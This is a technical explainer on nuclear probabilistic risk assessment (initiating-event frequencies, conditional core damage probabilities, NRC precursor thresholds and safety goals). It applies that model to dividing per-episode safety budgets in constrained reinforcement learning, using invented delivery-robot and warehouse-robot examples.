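# Initiating-Event Frequencies and Conditional Failure Probabilities: The Nuclear Model Applied to Per-Episode Safety Constraints

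## What do nuclear risk assessment and constrained reinforcement learning each measure?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for identifying what serious accidents could happen at a complex facility and estimating how often they would occur and what harm they would cause. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, trace PRA's general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and its first comprehensive use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

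Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer also assigns a numerical cost to unwanted outcomes, such as collisions, and limits how much cost the program may accumulate on average.

Nuclear risk assessment and constrained reinforcement learning both quantify an unwanted outcome and compare the result with a limit. Nuclear engineers multiply the frequency of each initiating event by the conditional probability of failure and add the products, so readers can see how much each event contributes to the total. Constrained reinforcement learning usually uses a single average, which doesn't show these separate contributions.

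### Initiating events and core damage

An initiating event is a disturbance to normal operation that requires safety systems to respond, such as a broken coolant pipe or the loss of power from outside the plant. It is not yet an accident. Analysts have some choice in how finely they divide these disturbances. For example, according to the NRC's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, they typically treat a manual plant shutdown as the initiating event for a weak earthquake and assume a loss of outside power for stronger ones.

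Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event, a diagram that branches at every safety function according to whether it succeeds or fails. The NRC illustrates this with a parachute jump, in which the initiating event is the leap from the plane. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it fails, the jumper lands safely if the reserve opens and dies if it doesn't. Each path from the leap to an outcome is called an accident sequence, including those in which the jumper survives.

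The most important outcome in a reactor study is core damage. Siu and colleagues use the term for fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped to the environment. Core damage can therefore happen without harming anyone outside the plant. It also comes before melting. In the Three Mile Island accident, the fuel first melted about 40 minutes after it was first damaged. Analysts need a criterion they can check in a calculation, so they often set one in advance. One major NRC study of pressurized-water reactors used the point at which the water level fell to the top of the active fuel, with no prospect of imminent reflooding.

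### Why a frequency is not a probability

The frequency of an event is the average number of times it occurs per unit of time, usually a year. If a plant loses outside power with a frequency of 0.05 per year, the average gap between losses is 20 years. Siu and colleagues stress that the losses do not follow a schedule. Two may come close together, and a long period without one does not mean that another is due.

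A probability is a pure number between 0 and 1. A frequency has units and no upper limit, as Calley and Knudsen (2016), in *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications*, explain in a training course for the NRC. An event that happens ten times a year has a frequency of 10 per year, and no probability can equal 10. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to choose a period. If events arrive at random at a steady rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time t is

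P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−λt)

When λt is small, the expected number of events, λt, is almost equal to the probability of at least one event, so a λt of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.00995. The difference grows with λt, and a λt of 0.5 gives a probability of only 0.39. Calley and Knudsen apply the formula to 100 plants that each run for 40 years, with one core-damage accident expected per 10,000 years at each plant. Over those 4,000 plant-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.4 and the probability of at least one is 0.33.

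Frequency and probability are nearly equal at small values, which probably explains why people confuse them. The NRC warns in its glossary that interchanging the terms is incorrect, yet its one-sentence public entry *Core damage frequency* describes the figure as an expression of "likelihood". For a single reactor over a single year, treating this frequency as a probability introduces almost no error. The error is larger for common events, and initiating events can be common.

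### The core damage sum

The remaining ingredient is conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Calley and Knudsen define it as

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In one example, B has a probability of 0.2 overall but 0.27 once A has occurred, because the two events are linked. Such links matter in a nuclear plant, where a single failure can disable several safety systems at once. Similarly, a parachutist's reserve may be less likely to open cleanly when a tangled main parachute is already trailing above it.

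The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is the probability of core damage given that a particular initiating event has happened. It measures how well the plant copes with the event, however rare the event is. Once an incident has occurred, its frequency is no longer relevant, so the NRC uses the CCDP without it. Siu and colleagues report that NRC staff calculate the CCDP after an incident and weigh it with other factors when they decide what kind of inspection team to send, and that a higher value generally brings a larger and more thorough inspection.

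Core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year, combines the two quantities:

CDF = f₁ × CCDP₁ + f₂ × CCDP₂ + … + fₙ × CCDPₙ

Here f₁ is the yearly frequency of the first initiating event on the analyst's list, CCDP₁ is the probability of core damage given that event, and so on down the list. Each product multiplies events per year by a probability, which has no units, so the results are all in accidents per year and can be added. In a worked example from Calley and Knudsen, a disturbance occurs 10 times a year and the probability that two safety systems both fail to respond is 0.00021, so the accident sequence has a frequency of 0.0021 per year. The 10 has to be a frequency because a probability cannot exceed 1.

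Suppose the parachutist jumps from aeroplanes 50 times a year, her main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and her reserve fails in one of every 100 cases where the main has failed. Aeroplane jumps then contribute 50 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0005 deaths per year. If she also jumps from a cliff twice a year with a single parachute as reliable as her main one, those jumps contribute 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. The total is 0.0025 deaths per year, and cliff jumps account for four fifths of it. She needs the separate terms, not just the total, to tell whether giving up cliff jumping or buying a better reserve would reduce her risk more.

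Siu and colleagues derive the multiplication from a simple model in which initiating events arrive at random at a steady rate, and each leads to failure with a fixed probability, regardless of how earlier ones turned out. Failures then also arrive at random, at a rate equal to the event rate times the failure probability. Separate streams of accidents combine into one stream whose rate is the sum of their rates. Siu and colleagues add that the equations no longer apply if the assumptions fail.

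If 10 initiating events occur each year, with an average failure probability of 0.00021 each, the expected number of failures is 0.0021 a year, even if the events come in clusters. Converting that average into the probability of an accident within a given period is valid only if events arrive independently and at a steady rate. The calculated total also leaves out any accident that starts from an unlisted event, so the list of events must be complete.

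### Policies, episodes and budgets

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the program receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy, which is the rule that selects an action in each state. The set-up is a Markov decision process when the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

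A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a budget for the total. In the notation of Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, J_R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Tetteh and Fleming set a budget of 25 for simulated robots whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. In the running tasks, every step above a speed limit costs 1, so the constraint caps the average number of speeding steps at 25 per episode. As with core damage, the cost counts crossings of a chosen threshold, here a speed, and doesn't measure whether anyone would be harmed.

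This expected cost resembles a frequency more than a probability because it is an average count per unit of exposure, with the episode in place of the year. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the budget can be any positive value up to the number of steps in the episode, so it can exceed 1, unlike a probability.

### When expected cost is a probability

A designer who wants to limit the probability of a violation, meaning the unwanted outcome that the constraint is there to limit, can get it by changing the cost. Let C equal 1 for an episode that contains a violation and 0 for an episode that does not. Then

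E[C] = 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation) = P(violation)

If an episode costs 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. A budget of 0.001 then allows a violation in one episode out of 1,000 on average, regardless of the situations that arise in those episodes.

The expected cost of an episode equals the probability of a violation if the total cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. Costs normally accrue step by step, so the designer must either end the episode at the first violation, which is natural when the violation is a crash, or add a marker to the state that records that one has already occurred. If every unsafe step costs 1, the total is a count of unsafe steps, and its expected value can be far larger than the probability of a violation. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost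 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its expected cost is 10, but if each unit of cost is one unsafe step, its violation probability is 0.1.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode also limits the probability that the episode contains any, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound. For an episode with steps numbered 0 to T and a permitted violation probability δ, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step. The total cost of an episode is therefore the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is zero or less, the policy averages at most δ unsafe steps per episode, so the probability that an episode contains any is at most δ.

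The reverse does not follow, because a policy that rarely enters the unsafe region but stays there for many steps can meet the probability limit and still exceed the limit on the count. The guarantee also weakens slightly, by an amount proportional to δ and T, when the algorithm discounts later steps, giving them less weight.

Some researchers reject averages of either kind for dangerous settings. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object that a limit on expected violation lets a robot occasionally enter unsafe states. They accept only policies with zero probability of reaching an unsafe state during an episode, and they assume a starting state that makes this possible. Core damage frequency is a small positive number, and regulators limit it without requiring it to be zero. Its closest counterpart in reinforcement learning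 is therefore the milder limit on expected violation, with a cost of 1 for each episode that contains a violation.

### What a per-episode budget merges

The expected cost in constrained reinforcement learning is the counterpart of the nuclear sum, but it averages over all episodes. The distribution of those episodes depends on the starting states, the environment's behavior and the policy. A budget on expected cost is therefore a pooled constraint, which is a single cap on violations averaged over all episodes, whatever situations they contain.

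Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delivery robot A works on a busy street where somebody steps into its path in one episode out of 10, and it hits that person one time in 100. Robot B works on a quiet campus where somebody steps into its path in one episode out of 100, and it hits that person one time in 10. If the robots can't collide in any other way, each has a collision in one episode out of 1,000, which exactly meets a budget of 0.001. But robot B is ten times as likely to hit a person who steps into its path. If it moved to the busy street and behaved as it did on campus, it would collide in one episode out of 100, ten times the budget.

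A low average cost can hide very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies trained with constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, on a navigation task. The mean cost was 19 per episode, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The policies also earned little reward, so their low average cost did not come from competent driving. Tetteh and Fleming propose applying the budget to the worst tenth itself, which is a much stricter test. It would still not separate how often hard situations arise from how often the policy fails in them, because it ranks episodes only by outcome. The worst tenth might contain easy situations that the policy handled badly, or hard ones in which any policy would have failed.

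*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a formulation closer to the nuclear one. It limits the expected remaining cost after every sequence of states and actions that can occur, so a situation that arises once in a million episodes is constrained as strictly as one that arises daily. Like a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the limit concerns how well the system handles a situation once it has arisen. However, it applies to individual states and histories rather than to a list of named dangers with a frequency for each.

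For each robot, a nuclear analyst would record how often people step into its path and how often it then hits them, and would multiply the two numbers only at the end. Can the designer of a learned policy divide a safety target in the same way, attributing how often danger arises to the environment and what happens next to the policy?

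## Where do the nuclear numbers come from?

Core damage is too rare for analysts to estimate one plant's core damage frequency by counting its accidents. Initiating events are far more common, so analysts count those to get the frequency in each term of the core damage sum. They calculate the other factor, the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), from a model of the plant and the failure records of its components.

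### Counting initiating events

When a US reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its operator files a report with the NRC, and engineers at Idaho National Laboratory sort the reported events by type. In *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Johnson and Ma (2023) counted an event only if it began while the reactor was critical, meaning its chain reaction was self-sustaining, and involved an unplanned trip, or sudden shutdown. They measured operating time in reactor-critical-years, each of which is 8,760 hours of critical operation, so time spent shut down for refuelling does not count.

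From 2009 to 2020, US reactors lost outside power 32 times in about 1,103 reactor-critical-years:

32 / 1,103 = 0.029 per reactor-critical-year

That is about one loss every 34 years of operation. A steam generator tube rupture is much rarer. In a pressurized-water reactor, thin tubes separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the clean water that boils to drive the turbine, and a broken tube lets radioactive water leak across. Johnson and Ma found three ruptures in about 1,962 reactor-critical-years, which gives a frequency of about 0.0018, or one in 560 years. Ordinary trips that do not directly affect the plant's ability to remove heat are far more common, occurring about 0.4 times a year at each pressurized-water reactor.

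Johnson and Ma chose a separate period for each type of event. They wanted each period to have a steady frequency and conditions like today's, and to be long enough to contain a useful number of events. They went back to 1988 for tube ruptures but only to 2009 for losses of outside power. Old records can overstate current frequencies; reactor trips, for example, have become less common. Even a small change in the period can change the estimate. No US reactor lost outside power during critical operation in 2021, 2022 or 2023. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) added those years, so the same 32 events were spread over 1,362 reactor-critical-years and the frequency fell to 0.0235 per reactor-critical-year. Starting in 2003 or earlier would have included the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to eight operating reactors at once.

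Some losses also come in groups. From 2009 to 2023, six incidents each cut power to more than one reactor at the same site, causing 13 of the 43 losses in that period. The 43 include losses at reactors that were already shut down. Johnson and Ma mostly treat each reactor's loss as an independent event, though they acknowledge that this is open to question. Because of the grouping, there are fewer independent events than losses, so the estimate is less certain than it looks.

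### When the record holds few events or none

If an event has never happened, dividing zero by the years of operation gives a frequency of zero. The event would then drop out of the core damage sum, however bad its consequences. For sparse data, Idaho's analysts use a slightly different estimate:

estimated frequency = (events + 0.5) / years

For tube ruptures this is 3.5 / 1,962 = 0.0018, whereas plain division gives 0.0015.

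The extra half comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown frequency λ and updates it with data. Johnson and Ma start from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when the analyst has little other information. For event counts, it is proportional to 1/√λ. If events arrive at random at a steady rate, the probability of n events in T years is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives a distribution proportional to

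λ^(n − 0.5) × e^(−λT)

and the mean of that distribution is (n + 0.5) / T. The half adds less than 2 percent to a count of 32 and about 17 percent to a count of three. With a count of zero, it supplies the whole estimate.

In Johnson and Ma's regional figures, for example, reactors in the southeastern United States had no power losses that began in the grid in 622.5 reactor-critical-years, which gives an estimated frequency of 0.5 / 622.5 = 0.0008 per year. Reactors in Texas also had none, but in only 55 reactor-critical-years, which gives 0.009. The Texas estimate is eleven times higher because the record is eleven times shorter, so it is not evidence that the Texas grid is worse. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90 percent range for the southeast runs from about 0.000003 to 0.003, a factor of about a thousand.

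An industry average may also describe a particular plant poorly. Johnson and Ma found that the frequency of power losses varied between plants, with a 90 percent range from 0.0014 to 0.07 per year. They describe this variation with a distribution that an analyst can update with one plant's history. The update has the same effect as starting the plant's record with 1.05 losses in 44.45 years. If one plant has run for 15 reactor-critical-years without a loss and another has had two losses in the same time, the first plant's estimate is 1.05 / 59.45 = 0.018 per year and the second's is 3.05 / 59.45 = 0.051. Dividing each plant's losses by its 15 years would have given 0 and 0.13.

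### Building a conditional core damage probability

To calculate a CCDP, an analyst starts with the event tree for the initiating event. After a loss of outside power, the reactor has to shut down, emergency generators have to start, pumps have to keep water flowing over the core, and eventually somebody has to restore the outside supply. The analyst gives each branch a probability conditional on everything that has happened along that path.

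Whole safety systems fail too rarely for analysts to estimate most of these probabilities by counting failures. Instead, they draw a fault tree for each system, a diagram that starts with the system's failure and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They stop at failures common enough to have their own records, such as a generator that does not start.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has two emergency generators and needs only one. Each has a probability of 0.005 of failing to start, 0.02 of stopping within 24 hours and 0.01 of being out for maintenance when the plant needs it. Any of these leaves the plant without that generator, so the analyst adds them and gets about 0.035. The plant loses emergency power only if both generators fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.035 × 0.035, or about 0.0012.

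The two generators' failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Both generators might burn the same contaminated fuel, or the same technician might make the same mistake on each. Analysts call this common-cause failure and give it a separate probability. If that is 0.001 in this example, the probability that both generators fail rises to 0.0022. Common-cause failure also limits how much better equipment helps. Halving each generator's independent failure probability would cut the independent part of the total to a quarter, but the total would fall only to 0.0013.

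Analysts treat human error in the same way. If operators could connect a spare supply by hand but failed in one case out of 10, the probability of having no power would fall to 0.00022. Analysts have much less data on such actions than on generators, so they usually have to judge the probability of error from the time available, the staff's training and the difficulty of the task.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, collects records of how often hardware components had to work, how long they ran and how often they failed. The 2020 update of the NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, which supply the numbers for the agency's plant models, used the most recent 15 years of data.

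*System Study* (Ma, 2025) uses the fault trees for 93 US reactors to calculate the probability that emergency power fails when outside power is lost. The mean is 0.00179 over a 24-hour mission and 0.00057 if the generators only have to start. These figures include common-cause failure and maintenance but leave out human error and recovery by operators, so that they reflect only the equipment.

Ma also grouped the reactors by how much backup they have. The mean 24-hour failure probability is 0.0030 for plants that need one of two emergency sources, 0.0013 for those that need one of three, and 0.00045 for those that need one of four or more. Each step cuts the probability by a factor of only two or three. If the generators failed independently, adding a third with a 3 or 4 percent failure rate would cut it by a factor of about 30. Differences between plants probably account for part of the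 gap, but shared causes and shared supporting equipment, such as cooling, likely explain much of it.

Analysts can sometimes estimate a conditional probability directly from plant records. For example, a reactor trip can cause a loss of outside power, because the sudden loss of the plant's output disturbs the electrical system. Johnson and Ma found one such case among 787 trips from 2009 to 2023. The sparse-data formula for a probability adds 0.5 to the number of failures and 1 to the number of opportunities, so the estimate is 1.5 / 788 = 0.0019. Eide, Gentillon and colleagues (2005), in *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, had estimated 0.0053 for 1997 to 2004. An analyst who includes this possibility in the event tree for a trip must remove the same cases from the count of initiating events to avoid counting them twice. Here the correction only lowers the frequency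 of power losses from 0.0236 to 0.0231 per year.

### Working through one accident sequence

Engineers call the loss of both outside and emergency power a station blackout. Batteries and steam-driven pumps can cool the core for a while, but eventually the plant needs its main electrical supply back. In simplified form, the frequency of core damage by this route is

frequency of power losses × P(emergency power fails) × P(no recovery in time)

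The first factor is 0.0235 per reactor-critical-year and the second is Ma's 0.00179. The third depends on how long the plant can manage without power, which varies with its batteries and pumps. For illustration only, we can assume that core damage follows if outside power is still off after eight hours.

Johnson and Ma fitted a separate curve to the recovery times for each cause, using data from 1997 to 2023. The table lists their probabilities for eight hours and the number of losses from each cause during critical operation. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

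| Cause of the loss | Losses, 2009–2023 | Losses per reactor-critical-year | Probability that power is still off after 8 hours | Losses longer than 8 hours, per reactor-critical-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 10 | 0.0073 | 0.449 | 0.0033 |
| Switchyard beside the plant | 9 | 0.0066 | 0.150 | 0.0010 |
| Regional grid | 7 | 0.0051 | 0.101 | 0.0005 |
| Equipment within the plant | 6 | 0.0044 | 0.239 | 0.0011 |
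| All causes | 32 | 0.0235 | 0.25 | 0.0059 |

Using the average of 0.25, the calculation is

0.0235 × 0.00179 × 0.25 = 0.0000105 per reactor-critical-year

or about one core-damage accident in 95,000 years of operation. The CCDP for this sequence alone is 0.00179 × 0.25 = 0.00045. A full CCDP for the loss of outside power would add every other path to core damage, including those in which the generators work but the cooling pumps fail.

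Weather causes less than a third of power losses but more than half of the long ones. A plant with an average number of power losses could therefore have a much higher CCDP than another plant if hurricanes caused most of its losses. An analyst who treats all losses as one initiating event would miss this difference unless the recovery probability reflected the local mix of causes.

The simple product has other weaknesses. It assumes that emergency power is equally likely to fail whatever cut the outside supply, but a storm that brings down power lines might also flood the generators. It uses a mean, which the worst cases pull upward; the median in Ma's results is 0.00024, about a seventh of the mean. It also counts the eight hours from the loss of outside power, although a generator might run for most of a day before it stops, leaving more time for repairs.

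### Scoring events that really happened

The same models can show how close a real incident came to core damage. The analyst sets the frequency of the event that occurred to 1 and the others to 0, which leaves only that event's conditional core damage probability (CCDP). The analyst also changes the model to match what went wrong, for example by marking a generator as failed if it did not start. Equipment that worked during the incident can still fail in the calculation, so the result measures how much protection was left.

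The NRC has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of operating experience, and the Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979. An early assessment, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), reported about 230 potentially significant precursors between 1969 and 1981. The industry objected that the analysts' standardized event trees overlooked features of individual plants that would have made some events less serious. The NRC's analysts now use plant-specific models.

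The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives three thresholds. An event with a CCDP of at least 1 in a million is generally a precursor, one with at least 1 in 10,000 is an important precursor, and one with at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The lowest threshold is higher at some plants, where an initiating event counts as a precursor only if its CCDP exceeds that of an unrecoverable loss of either the main feedwater or the condenser, the normal means of removing heat. This rule excludes uncomplicated trips.

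Because the precursor threshold varies by plant, an event can have a higher conditional core damage probability (CCDP) than another and still not be a precursor. On July 24, 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost outside power, tripped, and started its emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists this event as a precursor with a CCDP of 4 in a million. Four months earlier, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant caused a trip and a partial loss of outside power. That event had a CCDP of 6 in a million but did not qualify, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

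The South Texas score is also about a hundred times lower than the 0.00045 in the worked example. The NRC's plant model includes equipment and operator actions that the three-factor product leaves out, and South Texas has three emergency generators per reactor. The worked example illustrates the method and is not an estimate for a real plant.

Sometimes a safety system is out of action but no initiating event occurs. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability over the period when the plant was vulnerable:

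increase = frequency × length of the period × (CCDP with the fault − CCDP without it)

and adds the results for all the initiating events. Suppose a generator is out of service for 96 days, or 0.26 years, and this raises the CCDP for a loss of outside power from an invented 0.0001 to 0.001. With 0.0235 losses a year, the increase is about 5.6 in a million, which is enough to make the fault a precursor. The frequency matters again here because the dangerous event might have happened but did not.

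In 2024, the NRC's contractors reviewed 165 event reports and selected 24 for analysis. Nine of these were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth precursor that had no event report. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. Counting incidents would hide this because a minor fault would count as much as a near miss.

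### What the US targets apply to

Siu and colleagues describe the two numerical objectives in the NRC's 1986 safety goals for people who live near nuclear plants. For an average person living nearby, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

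Checking these objectives directly would require modeling radiation, weather and evacuation, so the NRC uses simpler measures. Core damage frequency stands in for the cancer objective, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material stands in for the prompt-death objective. The usual benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The station blackout sequence above would contribute about a tenth of that.

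Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC wrote for operators who want to change the terms of their licences, adds limits on increases in risk:

- If a change would raise core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will generally consider it without a detailed calculation of the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000.
- If the increase would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
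- If the increase would be more than 1 in 100,000, the NRC will not normally approve the change.

The corresponding limits for large early releases are ten times lower. Suppose an operator wants to keep generators out of service longer during maintenance, which would raise the probability of losing emergency power from 0.00179 to 0.0022. In the worked example, core damage frequency would rise by 0.0235 × 0.00041 × 0.25, or about 2.4 in a million. The change would fall in the middle band, so the decision would depend partly on risks unrelated to the generators.

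Meeting the numbers does not guarantee approval. Siu and colleagues stress that the NRC's decisions are "risk-informed", meaning that staff also consider whether the plant complies with existing rules, keeps several independent layers of protection, has adequate safety margins and will monitor the effects of the change. In October 2024, the NRC proposed a more flexible approach for new reactor designs in a draft of Part 53 of its regulations. The draft required applicants to propose their own measures of total plant risk, with a target for each, and to get the NRC's approval for them, rather than setting one core damage limit for every design. This approach suits designs for which core damage, as engineers define it for today's reactors, has no clear meaning.

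The benchmark of 1 in 10,000 applies to the sum over all initiating events, and the NRC does not divide it into fixed quotas. Two plants could each have a total of 5 in 100,000, one with ten events contributing equally and the other with a single event contributing nearly all of it. Both would meet the benchmark, although a reviewer might well object that the second depends too heavily on one set of safeguards.

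Regulators can still set a requirement for a single event when a risk assessment shows that it matters. After such assessments drew attention to station blackouts, the NRC introduced a rule in 1988 that requires each plant to withstand one and keep the core cool for a specified time, which varies by plant. Unlike the benchmark, this rule sets out what the plant must do once the event has happened, and a plant cannot satisfy it by having low risks elsewhere.

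## How is an accident target divided between the environment and a learned policy?

A designer can divide a safety target for a learned policy by working the core damage sum backwards, from the allowed total to how often the policy may fail in each kind of danger.

Suppose a warehouse robot, controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, carries goods along aisles where people also work. Its owner will accept 0.01 collisions with a person per year, or one per 100 years of operation. All the numbers for this robot are invented.

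### Working back from the total

The designer first lists the kinds of dangerous situation the robot can meet. Each kind is called a situation class and corresponds to an initiating event in the nuclear model. This robot has three classes: a person steps into its path, its load shifts while it is braking, and its sensors fail while a person is nearby.

For a class z, let N_z be the number of such situations in a year and V_z the number of them that end in a collision. The arrival rate λ_z is the expected value of N_z. The conditional failure probability p_z is the long-run proportion of these situations that end in a collision:

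p_z = E[V_z] / E[N_z]

The expected number of collisions from class z is therefore λ_z × p_z. Adding up the classes gives the expected number of collisions per year, F:

F = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

This is the core damage sum with the policy in place of the plant, and it also holds when dangerous situations come in clusters. But it requires every collision to belong to exactly one class. If a load shifts while the robot is braking for a person who has stepped out, the designer needs a rule for classifying any resulting collision, such as assigning it to whichever event came first.

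The designer then gives each class a share of the target, F_z, so that the shares add up to no more than 0.01. To keep the collisions from class z within its share, λ_z × p_z must be at most F_z, which means

p_z ≤ F_z / λ_z

This cap on the failure probability in one class is a conditional limit. If the policy meets the limit in every class, the total cannot exceed the target.

| Situation class | Arrivals per year | Share of the target (collisions per year) | Conditional limit |
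|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps into path | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 in a million |
| Load shifts while braking | 10 | 0.004 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Sensors fail near a person | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in 100 |

Sensor failures are so rare that the policy is allowed to fail 2,000 times as often in one as when somebody steps out, even though sensor failures have the smallest share of the target. In some classes the formula gives a limit above 1, which doesn't constrain the policy. If part of the ceiling fell in front of the robot once in 2,000 years and that class had a share of 0.001, the limit would be 2, and the robot would not need to respond.

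*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check for a BMW system that drives in traffic jams without the driver watching the road. For a short-lived danger, the analyst first assumes the car fails every time. If the resulting risk is a small enough part of the total, the car needs no special safeguard against it.

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, also divide a tolerable accident rate by the frequency of a scenario to get the acceptable proportion of failures. However, they apply the whole tolerable rate to each scenario rather than a share of it. In the warehouse, that would give limits of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and a total of up to 0.03 collisions a year, three times the target. Each new scenario would raise the possible total further,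 unless the regulator lowered the rate to compensate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, avoid this by requiring the sum over all failure modes, weighted by how often each condition arises, to stay below one total.

Nuclear regulators already make one requirement depend on how dangerous the surroundings are. Under the method in the NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), how long a plant must withstand a blackout depends partly on how often its site is likely to lose outside power and how long repairs would take. A plant that needs one of its two emergency generators, each 95 percent reliable, must last 4 hours at a site with the most dependable outside power and 16 hours at a site with the least dependable.

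The warehouse calculation simplifies by treating the arrival rates as properties of the warehouse and the failure probabilities as properties of the policy. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that a vehicle's exposure to different scenarios depends on the system driving it. Similarly, a robot that takes corners faster will probably surprise more people.

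### Situations and episodes

Constrained reinforcement learning normally sets its budget per episode, so the designer has to convert the yearly target. If an episode is one delivery run and the robot makes 20,000 runs a year, a target of 0.01 collisions a year becomes 0.01 / 20,000 per run, or 5 collisions in 10 million runs.

The conditional limits apply to situations, and an episode may contain none or several. On average, somebody steps into the robot's path in one run out of 20, but a run through a busy aisle might include five such cases. If the policy fails independently with probability p in each of n situations, the probability of at least one failure in the run is

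1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n × p when n × p is small. For several classes, the same approximation is

P(violation in an episode) ≈ m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ

where m_z is the expected number of situations of class z in one episode. The right-hand side is exactly the expected number of violations per episode, which is nearly equal to the probability of at least one if a second violation in the same episode is very unlikely compared with a single one.

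For the warehouse robot, the sum is 5 in 10 million. If collisions are independent, using this sum as the probability of at least one collision gives an error of around one in 10 trillion. The approximation is worse when failures are likely. With two situations in an episode and an independent failure probability of 0.5 in each, the expected number of violations is 1 but the probability of at least one is 0.75. The approximation can also fail when violations are rare, if they come in groups. If a robot with failed sensors always hit three people before it stopped, the expected number of collisions would be three times the probability of at least one. Ending the episode at the first collision removes this problem.

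The arrival rate and the failure probability must also refer to the same unit. Suppose the 1,000 cases of somebody stepping out all occur in 200 busy runs, five in each. A policy that fails in 5 cases in a million will have a collision in about 25 busy runs in a million. Multiplying 25 in a million by the 200 busy runs gives the correct figure of 0.005 collisions a year, while multiplying it by the 1,000 cases gives 0.025, which is five times too high.

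Some dangers have no clear starting moment, such as when a robot drives alongside people for hours and could swerve into them at any time. Werling and colleagues handle these cases by multiplying the fraction of time a vehicle spends in the situation by the number of failures per hour while it is there. If the warehouse robot spent 500 hours a year beside people and this danger's share of the target was 0.001 accidents a year, the limit would be 2 failures in a million hours. Levy and Perl give sensor noise a weight of 1 because it is always present, so its failure figure must be a rate per hour. A probability per encounter could not be added to the other terms to give accidents per hour.

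### What a pooled constraint permits

A pooled constraint applies only to the total, so a balanced policy and a lopsided policy can both meet it exactly. The balanced policy is at the conditional limit in every class. The lopsided policy is safer in the two more common classes but much worse when the sensors fail.

| Situation class | Balanced policy: failure probability | Balanced policy: collisions per year | Lopsided policy: failure probability | Lopsided policy: collisions per year |
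|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps into path | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Load shifts while braking | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Sensors fail near a person | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Total | | 0.01 | | 0.01 |

The lopsided policy hits somebody in about one sensor failure out of 12, which is eight times the conditional limit. A policy that hit somebody in one sensor failure out of 10 and never in any other situation would also satisfy the pooled constraint. If sensor failures happened less than 0.01 times a year, a policy that hit somebody in every sensor failure would satisfy the pooled constraint too.

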